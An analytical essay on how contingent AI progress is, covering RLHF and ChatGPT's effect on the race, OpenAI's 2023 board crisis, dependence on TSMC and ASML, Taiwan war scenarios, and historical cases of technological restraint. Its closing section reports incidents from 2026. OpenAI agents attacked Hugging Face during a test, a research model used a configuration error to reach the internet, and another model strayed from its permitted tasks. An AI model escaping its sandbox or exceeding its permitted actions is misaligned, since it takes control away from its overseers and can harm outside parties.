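Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He argued that RLHF made little difference to profits at the time, because companies could instead train a model to imitate good answers written by people, which worked nearly as well. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that someone would do it. He thought that avoiding RLHF would have left models with hidden abilities, making progress slower at first and more sudden later.

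He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over about three years. Three-tenths of a per cent of three years is a little over three days, which fits his estimate that he had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, replied that RLHF was about the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He didn't think other companies would soon have done the same, because the only other laboratory he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its people came from OpenAI. He overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow, but that wasn't fully independent of OpenAI either, because one of its leading researchers, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on RLHF for language models there.

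Christiano answered that ChatGPT differed in other ways. It was much easier to use, the public could talk to it directly, and the underlying model had improved a lot since 2020. Most people hadn't noticed that improvement, so they saw two years of progress all at once. He expected that a chatbot trained only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

OpenAI had sold text-davinci-002, a model trained on examples without full RLHF, and its successor, text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them. But one commenter who had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. The models may also have differed in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

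The other comparison is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened or insulted some of its first users. Habryka thought that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that this made it much harder to sell. But he was relying on a guess by Gwern about the training, and Christiano thought Microsoft had simply done the job badly. Google had trained LaMDA without RLHF, but it didn't repeat itself the way Sydney did.

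Habryka's argument is strongest when it concerns embarrassing answers. A slightly less helpful chatbot does a company less harm than one that threatens customers, as Meta's withdrawal of Galactica after three days suggests. Without RLHF, companies would have needed longer to make a chatbot presentable, probably by months, since they could also have filtered answers and collected better examples. Dafoe's longer estimate of two years is for how long the market would have taken to develop RLHF itself, and companies could have launched chatbots without it.

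They also disagreed about what ChatGPT had done to investment. Habryka credited it with about $10 billion of extra spending on AI. Christiano first objected that people could make similar claims for GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips and many other causes, and that together these would explain far more than the total variation in investment. He later noticed a mistake in this objection. Independent effects don't add up directly, because it is their variances, the squares of their typical sizes, that add. A hundred independent causes that each move investment by $10 billion produce a typical variation of

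√(100 × 10²) = $100 billion

and not $1,000 billion. So a $10 billion effect from one product was quite possible.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they agreed on what counted as AI investment. Habryka was using a broad definition, under which investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion. An extra $10 billion was then 2 to 5% of a year's investment, which would add about one to two and a half weeks of progress if progress is proportional to investment. Christiano estimated overall that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at advanced AI than most investment was, and that a race would attract still more of it.

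Even Habryka's figure is short compared with the decades over which people have tried to forecast AI. But a count of weeks leaves out his larger worry, that ChatGPT brought Google and Microsoft into a race that smaller and, he thought, more careful laboratories had been leading. Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the work had been neutral at best. Christiano replied that doing something sooner is the main effect of most research. That applies to benefits as well as costs, so we can't tell from the size of the speed-up whether the work was worthwhile.

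### How long could the race have waited?

How much later the race would have begun depends on what one removes from history. The estimates below are judgments about when large companies would have started racing to sell general-purpose AI.

| What changes | What the estimate assumes | Plausible delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI doesn't release ChatGPT in 2022 | OpenAI and Microsoft still launch GPT-4 and the new Bing in the first half of 2023 | 2–6 months |
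| OpenAI closes at the end of 2021 | Anthropic, Character.AI and Google continue, and all of them know what GPT-3 could do | 6–18 months |
| Nobody founds OpenAI | There is no Anthropic, very large language models arrive 1–3 years late, and companies then take another 6–18 months to find out how many people want them | 1½–4½ years |

The top row is the most secure, because Bing's chatbot came out only ten weeks after ChatGPT, and GPT-4 five weeks after that. Microsoft might have taken longer without ChatGPT's example, but it had spent over a decade trying to compete with Google in search. GPT-4 was also much better than ChatGPT's first model, so its effect on the public could have been even more sudden.

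If OpenAI had closed in 2021, much would have depended on which company was willing to release a chatbot first. Anthropic had the best assistant but didn't want to start a race, and Google had the most to lose. Character.AI had neither reason to hold back, and its founders had left Google to release a chatbot. Its product could have convinced investors as its audience grew. OpenAI's former employees would also have taken their knowledge to other companies.

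The longest delay in the last row would have put the start of the race in the middle of 2027. That date is less likely than one near the middle of the range, because adding the delays assumes that companies would have waited for very large models before testing the market. Cheaper chips and a good product for programmers could have shortened both steps. But without Altman's email and the meeting at the Rosewood, fewer people would have been trying to build human-level AI as quickly as possible, and Google might have kept using language models mainly to improve search and translation.

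The delay to transformative AI would also have been shorter than the delay to the race, because chip makers and universities would have kept working and companies that started late could have spent faster to catch up. ChatGPT could therefore have started the race months early while bringing advanced AI forward by only a few weeks. Which company leads is much more contingent than when the race begins. Without OpenAI, Google would have been the obvious leader in 2023.

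### Five days in November

On 17 November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman resigned the same day. Altman's removal could have changed the direction of the leading company in the race. The directors could legally remove him because the nonprofit still controlled the business, and they had no duty to protect investors' profits. Four people could dismiss the head of the company, which is close to the command-and-control arrangement that Sterelny identifies as a source of contingency.

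Altman's removal lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to go. They included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman. The crisis also put at risk a planned share sale from which many employees stood to make a lot of money. The board briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic without reaching a deal. Late on 21 November it agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

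People still disagree about why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. In Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*, the journalist Karen Hao traced the crisis to ChatGPT, whose success had raised the stakes of arguments the company had always had. Willison thought The Atlantic's reporting strongly supported the view that the dispute was between releasing products quickly and moving carefully. Helen Toner, one of the directors, had co-written a paper that contrasted ChatGPT's release with Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back. But the board's second interim chief executive said the board hadn't acted over any specific disagreement about safety. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow says the board fired Altman over alleged dishonesty, and that the specific evidence wasn't public for a long time.

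This makes the crisis an imperfect test of whether a company could choose to slow down. The directors were trying to replace a leader, and they gave employees almost no explanation. They might have kept more of the staff if they had explained the decision more clearly or given Microsoft a few days' warning. The employees might also have had nowhere to go together if Microsoft had not offered to hire them.

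Even so, it is hard to see how the race would have stopped. If the board had held out, several hundred people who knew how to build GPT-4 would probably have gone to Microsoft, which could pay them and already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. The move would have delayed them by some months, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would have lost most of its influence over them. Google, Anthropic and Meta were also in the race by then, and OpenAI's board had no authority over those companies.

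## How much of AI's course rests on a few chip makers?

Competing AI companies could replace each other fairly easily, but nearly all of them depend on the same suppliers. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It prints them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. If either company stopped work, the leading AI laboratories would all run short of new chips at the same time.

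### From a design to a working chip

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design AI chips with specialised software and pay other companies to manufacture them. These chips are hard to make, even compared with other electronics. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD finding that chip production can take more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. A shortage of a single input can therefore stop production.

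The most difficult step is *lithography*, which prints the circuits. A machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer covered in light-sensitive chemicals, much as a photographer prints a picture. Finer circuits need light with a shorter wavelength. Chip makers have long used deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and for the finest parts of the newest chips they use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose wavelength is about 14 times shorter. Lasers produce this light by hitting 50,000 tiny drops of tin every second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine guides it with extremely smooth mirrors inside a vacuum.

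ASML has roughly 90% of the lithography market and 100% of the market for EUV machines, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024). But ASML makes only about 15% of an EUV machine itself. The rest comes from some 5,000 suppliers, including the German company Zeiss, which provides all the optics.

TSMC then uses these machines to turn wafers into chips. In the second quarter of 2026 it took a record 72.5% of contract chip makers' revenue, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4% (蘇, 2026, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*). Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have a 44% share this year of a broader market that includes companies making chips for themselves. TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is higher than either figure, because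 Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all use it.

An AI processor also needs *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that can supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Only three companies make much of it. According to Counterpoint Research, SK Hynix had 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung only 15%, so customers have more choice here than in lithography. But memory makers also buy EUV machines, so they depend on ASML too.

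The last difficult step is *advanced packaging*, which joins the processor and its memory on a shared base. TSMC leads here too. Zeng reports that the company is aiming for a packaging capacity of 125,000 wafers a month.

### Morris Chang's move to Taiwan

In the 1980s most chip companies designed their own chips and made them in their own factories. Some also made chips for other companies, but only to fill spare capacity, according to *Morris Chang is the father of the semiconductor foundry industry*. A small design company therefore had to rely on a competitor to make its chips. TSMC, founded in 1987, only manufactured chips for other companies and promised never to compete with its customers.

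Its founder, Morris Chang, could easily have stayed in Texas. He ran Texas Instruments' whole chip business for six years, then its struggling consumer division, and then lost hope of further promotion. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral history of Morris Chang* (2007), he says he agonised for more than two years before resigning without another job. He became president of General Instrument in New York, but found that it mainly bought and sold businesses. In 1985 he took charge of the Taiwanese government's industrial research institute.

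Chang may not have been the first to suggest a company like TSMC. Robert Tsao, who ran UMC, an older Taiwanese chip maker, says in the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011) that he proposed one in 1984. He says officials liked the idea but sent him to ask Chang, who was still in New York, and Chang advised the government that it wouldn't work. Tsao was a competitor recalling events from 27 years earlier, which is a reason to treat his account with some caution.

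He also describes how much the government had already done. Taiwan bought chip technology from the American company RCA in 1976 and sent about 30 engineers to learn it. By Tsao's account, the government later spent five years and $100 million on a second plant, then rented it cheaply to TSMC, along with 500 to 600 trainees.

So the plant, the engineers and perhaps the idea would have existed without Chang. He brought long experience of running large factories, which would have been harder to find in Taiwan. UMC became a dedicated manufacturer in 1995, although by then it had TSMC's example to follow. Without Chang, a similar company would probably have started within about five years, quite possibly in Taiwan.

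TSMC's dominance came much later. Around 2000, more than 20 companies could make the most advanced chips. Each generation needed a more expensive factory, and companies dropped out until, by 2018, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were left. Intel then had years of trouble with its new manufacturing processes. Rising costs would probably have left only a few companies in any case, but Intel could have been the leader. TSMC's lead may not last. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips, the latest generation, to market before TSMC did.

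### How ASML became the only supplier

EUV lithography is another case of multiple discovery. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita, of the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented early results to a skeptical audience. The same year, researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs proposed a similar idea to the US government, whose reviewers replied that nobody would ever need to print such small features. By 1988 an American national laboratory was working on it too.

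Turning the idea into a machine was expensive. When the US government stopped paying for the research in the 1990s, Intel kept it going. In 1997 Intel and its partners formed a consortium, EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to the national laboratories. A toolmaker would then have to build the machines, but the US government wouldn't let the consortium license the technology to Nikon or Canon, the Japanese companies that led the world market, because it wanted American companies to regain the lead.

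Two American firms, Ultratech and SVG Lithography, looked most capable of building EUV machines, according to Semiconductor Digest's *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question*. VerWey explains that Intel didn't think it could rely on SVG and pushed for ASML, which joined in 1999. In return, ASML promised to build a factory in the United States and to buy 55% of the components for its future EUV machines from American suppliers.

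A former head of the consortium later wrote that excluding the Japanese companies had prevented strong competition in EUV. The exclusion is probably one reason competition was weak, but Nikon and Canon also spent years on rival technologies. Both tried to develop EUV machines in Japan without access to the American programme, but Canon gave up by 2009 and Nikon in 2011.

ASML also bought companies it needed. In 2001 it took over SVG, the last American maker of lithography machines, which improved its chances of winning Intel's business. In 2012 it offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, a San Diego company working on the EUV light source, the last major technical obstacle.

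ASML's customers also helped. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to contribute €1.38 billion to its research over five years and to pay €3.85 billion for 23% of its shares. ASML (2012) announced that it would pass all the money from the shares to its existing shareholders. A company that badly needed cash would be unlikely to do that, though VerWey describes ASML as strapped for cash at the time. The customers' money probably sped up EUV, but it may not have been essential.

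The delays below are judgments about what would have happened if each event had gone differently.

| Turning point | Who or what could have filled the gap | Plausible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chang founds TSMC, 1987 | UMC, or chip makers with spare capacity | Up to 5 years for a dedicated manufacturer |
| Intel's consortium saves the American research, 1997 | Research programmes in Japan and Europe | 3–8 years for EUV |
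| ASML joins the consortium, 1999 | SVG, or Nikon and Canon if the US had let them in | 0–5 years for EUV |
| ASML buys SVG, 2001 | ASML on its own, with SVG as a possible competitor | 0–2 years for EUV |
| Customers invest and ASML buys Cymer, 2012 | Loans, with Cymer as an independent supplier | 1–3 years for EUV |

If the US government had admitted Nikon in 1997, the world might now have two suppliers of EUV machines, so the monopoly was less inevitable than the development of the technology.

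### AI without EUV

A delay to EUV wouldn't have delayed AI by the same amount, because chip makers found other ways to improve their chips. In the mid-1990s the industry expected to need a new kind of lithography by 2005, but the first products containing EUV-made chips went on sale only in 2019. In the intervening years, engineers printed finer circuits with DUV machines by using more passes. This works but is slower and more expensive. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and nine with EUV.

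Sandia National Laboratories, which helped develop EUV, claims in *Decades of innovation* that the recent advances in AI would have been impossible without it. That claim is too strong, because TSMC made Nvidia's A100 without EUV, and by most accounts OpenAI trained GPT-4 on A100s.

Later AI chips did depend on EUV. Suppose that without it, today's chips could do only a third as much calculation for the same money. If training compute grows fivefold each year, companies would be behind by

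ln(3) / ln(5) ≈ 0.7 years

or about eight months. The gap would widen as chips got harder to improve with DUV.

### If the supply of chips stopped

Losing a factory that everyone depends on would do more damage than never having had it, because companies would have no time to adapt. For a rough estimate of how much AI progress would slow, suppose training compute grows fivefold each year and better algorithms make it three times as effective, so effective compute grows fifteenfold. If the chip supply stopped and training compute stayed level, effective compute would grow only threefold each year.

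Scaling laws suggest comparing these on a logarithmic scale, because each multiplication of compute brings a similar improvement. On that scale, progress continues at

ln(3) / ln(15) ≈ 41%

of its former rate. During a three-year interruption, AI would make about 1.2 years of normal progress. If growth then returned to its old rate, AI would be about 1.8 years behind.

Both inputs are uncertain. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says training compute has grown about 4 times a year since 2010, while Epoch AI's estimate of 5 times is for the largest language models since 2020. Threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency matches the rate in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on Cotra's forecast, but Epoch AI's post on software progress says it could be tenfold.

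| Growth in compute | Growth from algorithms | Progress without new chips | Delay from a 3-year interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 3× a year | 41% | 1.8 years |
| 4× a year | 3× a year | 44% | 1.7 years |
| 5× a year | 10× a year | 59% | 1.2 years |
| 5× a year | 3× a year, but half as fast without new chips | 20% | 2.4 years |

In the last row, "half as fast" is measured on a logarithmic scale, so algorithms improve by a factor of about 1.7 a year. A slowdown like this is likely, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Many future gains could also be small if models stopped growing, since the biggest gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured depended on scale.

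On the other hand, training compute wouldn't stop growing immediately. A company that uses a tenth of its chips for its largest training run could use all of them, which would allow another 1.4 years of fivefold annual growth but leave fewer chips for customers and experiments.

### A war over Taiwan

The most likely cause of a long interruption is a conflict between China and Taiwan. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) reports that many analysts put the chance of an invasion within ten years at 10% or more. It argues that an invasion would cut the West off from new AI chips and hurt Western AI much more than China's, because China has been building up its own chip industry.

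People have also explored this with strategy games in which players act as governments and AI companies. In about a third of the most recent games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), computing power was the main reason for China's actions toward Taiwan, and the Chinese military seized TSMC's plants. Western AI companies fell well behind in these games, and in some, China got the plants running again and benefited. The games are evidence of what informed players find plausible, but we can't use them to estimate the probability of a war.

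Restarting captured plants would probably be very hard. They need replacement parts from ASML and chemicals from Japan, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines remotely. A war would be more likely to leave everyone with fewer chips than to give them all to China.

It could also slow AI by damaging power plants and shipping, diverting chips to military uses, and killing or conscripting AI researchers, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). A war between nuclear powers could delay AI for far longer than the loss of Taiwan's factories would.

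TSMC has begun to spread its production. Its first plant in Arizona started commercial production in late 2024, and a second, for more advanced chips, should begin mass production in the third quarter of 2027, according to UA.News' *TSMC отримала рекордні 5,1 млрд доларів субсидій*. It also runs a plant in Japan, with another due in 2028, and expects to open one in Germany in 2027. In the first nine months of 2026, the company received a record $5.1 billion in subsidies from the American, Japanese, German and Chinese governments.

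These plants would only partly make up for the loss of Taiwan. The Arizona plant makes 4-nanometre chips, but Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* reports that TSMC already earns 8% of its wafer revenue from more advanced 2-nanometre ones. Packaging is also a weak point, since the Nvidia Blackwell chips that Arizona began making in 2025 still had to go to Taiwan to be packaged.

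If the loss of Taiwan stopped the growth of compute for two to five years, the calculation above implies that AI would arrive about one to four years late. The delay would be closer to one year if Samsung, Intel and the plants abroad could expand quickly and algorithms kept improving at their old rate.

### Export controls and China's own machines

The US government has leverage over ASML partly because of the promise the company made in 1999. VerWey explains that American components made the machines subject to US export controls, an outcome nobody had planned. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019.

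In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the best AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Netherlands and Japan added limits on some older chipmaking machines in 2023, and in December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its export restrictions. Policy on chips then became less consistent. In April 2025 the US government blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them again that summer. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. A rule in January 2026 let officials approve these sales case by case.

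The controls on machines also have gaps. China bought 41% of the systems ASML sold in 2024 and 33% in 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. None of these were EUV machines, but Chinese companies are reportedly upgrading some of the older ones through unofficial channels. SMIC has used DUV machines to make fairly advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei, at a higher cost than with EUV. China's CXMT raised its share of the world market for ordinary memory from 4% to 10% in a year, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

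China is also developing its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen. It could generate EUV light but hadn't yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

ASML took 13 years to get from its first prototypes, in 2006, to products in the shops. At the same pace, a Chinese prototype from 2025 would reach that stage in 2038. China will probably be faster, since its engineers know that the method works and can study ASML's design, but it still has to find or build replacements for thousands of specialised parts. The controls may keep China behind for years, but they also give it a strong reason to build its own machines, which may end ASML's monopoly sooner.

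### The date and the leading country

If chip factories were destroyed, people would still know how to build them. More than 2,800 people appear as authors in one history of EUV research that VerWey examined, and ASML's suppliers are spread across North America, Europe and Asia. As long as the world economy survived and people still wanted AI, companies would rebuild. The concentration of chip making therefore makes little difference to whether transformative AI arrives, though it could easily change when it arrives by a few years.

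It could make a bigger difference to which country leads. Suppose the United States has five times as much computing power as China when Taiwan's factories stop. American computing power then stays level, while China doubles its own each year with chips it makes at home. China would catch up after

ln(5) / ln(2) ≈ 2.3 years.

With these figures, the United States would still be ahead after a one-year interruption but behind after three years. China might not double its computing power every year, especially if a war also cut off its imports of chemicals and machine parts. If it didn't, the United States would keep its lead for longer, even with no new chips from Taiwan.

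## Have societies ever held back a technology they could build?

A war over Taiwan would slow AI down against almost everyone's wishes, but people have also held technologies back on purpose. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize argue that such restraint lasts only when a technology has good substitutes or its benefits are far in the future.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases that could test this claim. The group looks for situations in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm it might do to others. It has studied three cases in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere), and challenge trials, in which doctors test a vaccine by infecting volunteers.

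Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives a longer list in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), including cloning, fracking and genetically modified food, and concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. Valuable technologies can also be delayed for a long time when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. American pharmacies were selling penicillin by 1945, so this case is better evidence that technologies can be delayed than that people can refuse them.

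Maas, who studies the history of technological restraint, lists about 160 possible cases, many of them not yet analysed. Like the lists of multiple discoveries, these collections come from people looking for examples, so they can't show how common restraint is.

### Seven attempts

| Technology | What people gave up, or tried to | Who could defect | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Genetic copies of people | A skilled fertility clinic | Nearly 30 years so far |
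| Biological weapons | A cheap way to kill many people | Any state with good laboratories | 57 years so far in the United States, none in the Soviet Union |
| Nuclear power | Electricity without smoke or carbon dioxide | Any later government | 36 years so far without a working plant in Italy |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Research, and perhaps cheaper drugs | A few advanced laboratories | Since 2024, but nobody can make them yet |
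| Printing | Books the authorities disliked | Any printer across the border | A few weeks for a total ban in France |
| British machinery | Sales to foreign factories | Any mechanic who emigrated | Until 1843 in law, but only until about 1790 in practice for cotton spinning |
| Strong encryption | American sales abroad | Anyone with a computer | Less than ten years once the internet spread |

Scottish scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. Laws can't fully explain this, since the United States has no federal ban. Cloning is also dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a similar success rate in humans would mean many miscarriages and probably some very sick children.

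The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them, with no provision for inspections, opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Anthrax leaked from one of its military plants in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, but Russia's president didn't admit the cause until 1992. Even then the United States didn't restart its own programme. Competition therefore doesn't always force a country to copy a rival, at least when it already has nuclear weapons and has little use for biological weapons.

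Austria went furthest in rejecting nuclear power. It finished a plant at Zwentendorf but never switched it on, because 50.5% of voters opposed using it in a 1978 referendum. Italians voted against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident, and Germany closed its last three plants in 2023. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that such decisions can make a technology worse as well as rarer. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of building more by a constant fraction. Opposition and regulation then produced something like Arthur's lock-in in reverse. Engineers built fewer plants and learned less from them, so nuclear power stayed expensive and became easier to refuse.

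The newest case concerns hypothetical "mirror" bacteria. Many of life's molecules could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things use mostly one form of each. A bacterium made from the opposite forms might escape immune systems and natural predators. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such cells, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make them. They thought making one was at least a decade away. The warning shows that scientists will sometimes give up their own projects early, but nobody has yet had to hold back from using a working method.

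Attempts to hold back printing mostly failed. In January 1535 King Francis I of France banned all printing after Protestants put up posters attacking the Catholic Mass, but he backed down within weeks. French censors kept trying to control what people printed, but printers in Geneva could supply the forbidden books. The Ottoman Empire is a partial exception. It had almost no printing in Arabic script until the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg, though historians disagree about whether rulers forbade it or few people wanted it.

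Britain banned the export of many machines, and for a long time it also banned skilled workers from emigrating. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 with the designs in his head and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island the next year. Encryption also got past American export controls. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread over the internet from 1991, and his supporters later published its code as a printed book, which they could legally export. Barnett and colleagues say the government prosecuted developers, but it investigated Zimmermann for three years and never charged him. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

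### Do substitutes explain the difference?

The Mechanize rule fits most of these cases. Italy could burn gas and buy electricity from France, and a country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait decades for the clones to grow up. The printing press and strong encryption had no good substitutes.

But having a substitute makes restraint possible; it doesn't guarantee it. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons to use instead of biological ones, yet only the United States stopped developing biological weapons, so having a substitute can't explain the difference.

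Challenge trials are harder for the rule to explain. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts their value during the COVID-19 pandemic at $1 trillion to $10 trillion, plus at least 100,000 lives saved. The benefit would have come within months, and the substitute, an ordinary trial, was slower. Yet nobody ran a COVID-19 challenge trial until several vaccines had approval. AI Impacts thinks the ethics boards that approve medical research had little reason to hurry, because people blame them when a trial goes wrong but not when they prevent one.

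It also matters who would have received those trillions. Pfizer and Moderna could expect to sell about as many vaccines whether or not they released them earlier, so most of the gain from an earlier release would have gone to everybody else. Most of the gain from geoengineering would also go to others, since no country could keep a cooler climate to itself. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. A better rule might be that restraint lasts when the people who could break it would gain little themselves.

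AI looks hard to refuse by that rule, because the companies that build it expect to be paid for it. But the failures in the table also all involved technologies that one person could carry across a border. No one can do that with a data centre, and training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips from very few suppliers, which makes AI more like nuclear power. However, AI Impacts points out that an inspector may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine.

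Barnett and colleagues think the true test is nuclear weapons, which no other weapon can match. The world as a whole did not hold them back, but most countries that could have had them have gone without. More than 80 years after the first bomb, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. South Africa built six and took them apart. Japan and Germany could have built them but relied on American protection, which is a kind of substitute.

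### Forgetting how to build the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that people could to some extent uninvent nuclear weapons, although uninventing a technology is usually assumed to be impossible. Building a bomb takes tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people have but haven't written down, such as how to ride a bicycle. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, that knowledge would die with them, and anyone who later wanted a bomb would partly have to reinvent it.

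The physicists of the Manhattan Project badly underestimated how hard it would be to design the bomb, according to an article in The Independent. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought the design work would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

The United States has since lost some of this knowledge by accident. When it began refurbishing an old warhead in the 2000s, it needed a material code-named Fogbank that it had last made in the 1980s. Few records remained, almost all the experts had left, and relearning the process delayed the work by at least a year. But the engineers succeeded, and they would have done so sooner in an emergency. On this evidence, uninvention means a delay of some years, which could still be valuable by giving other countries time to notice and respond.

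AI would be harder to forget, because anyone who has downloaded a model's weights has a working copy, whereas someone with a drawing of a bomb still has to build it. Training a better model takes experience that companies don't publish, so during a long halt people could lose the ability to do it, but the models already released would remain in use.

### When it pays to race

All this assumes that the technology helps whoever builds it. Grace questions that assumption for AI that might kill everyone, including its makers. She starts with an ordinary arms race between two players. Building uses up 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does.

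Grace then adds a chance that building destroys everything, in which case both players lose 10 and any builder also loses the cost of building. At 50%, a player can expect:

| | Other player holds back | Other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

The best choice is now to do whatever the other player does. More generally, if *p* is the chance of destruction, building alone pays when

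9 − 20p > 0, or p < 45%

and building against another builder pays when

−1 − 10p > −10, or p < 90%.

Below 45% the game is a plain arms race. Between 45% and 90% both players can safely hold back if each trusts the other to do the same, and above 90% neither player has a reason to build.

Grace acknowledges that the payoffs are invented, and real players won't agree about *p*. If one company puts the danger at 5% and another at 60%, the first will build regardless of what the second does. Restraint therefore depends on persuading the most optimistic of those able to build, and optimists are more likely than others to start AI companies. Evidence of danger could still persuade them.

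### The pauses of 2026

Such evidence appeared in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that hadn't reliably kept to its permitted tasks in internal tests.

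Anthropic's record is more mixed. In February it withdrew a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, which reflects the kind of competitive pressure that determinists describe. In August it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next flagship model from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller experiments continued.

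These delays were real, and some put firms at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But in each case one firm delayed its own models for weeks and intended to resume afterwards. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day Amodei announced the delay.

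For a whole field to change course, everyone able to build the technology would have to stay away from it, including those who don't share the worry. Even a pause that everyone joins may not change a field's course. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. The following year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules, and the experiments resumed. By 1982 companies were selling insulin made by genetically altered bacteria. The biologists had made the work safer and delayed it somewhat, but they hadn't changed the field's direction.

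### Proposals for a slower pace

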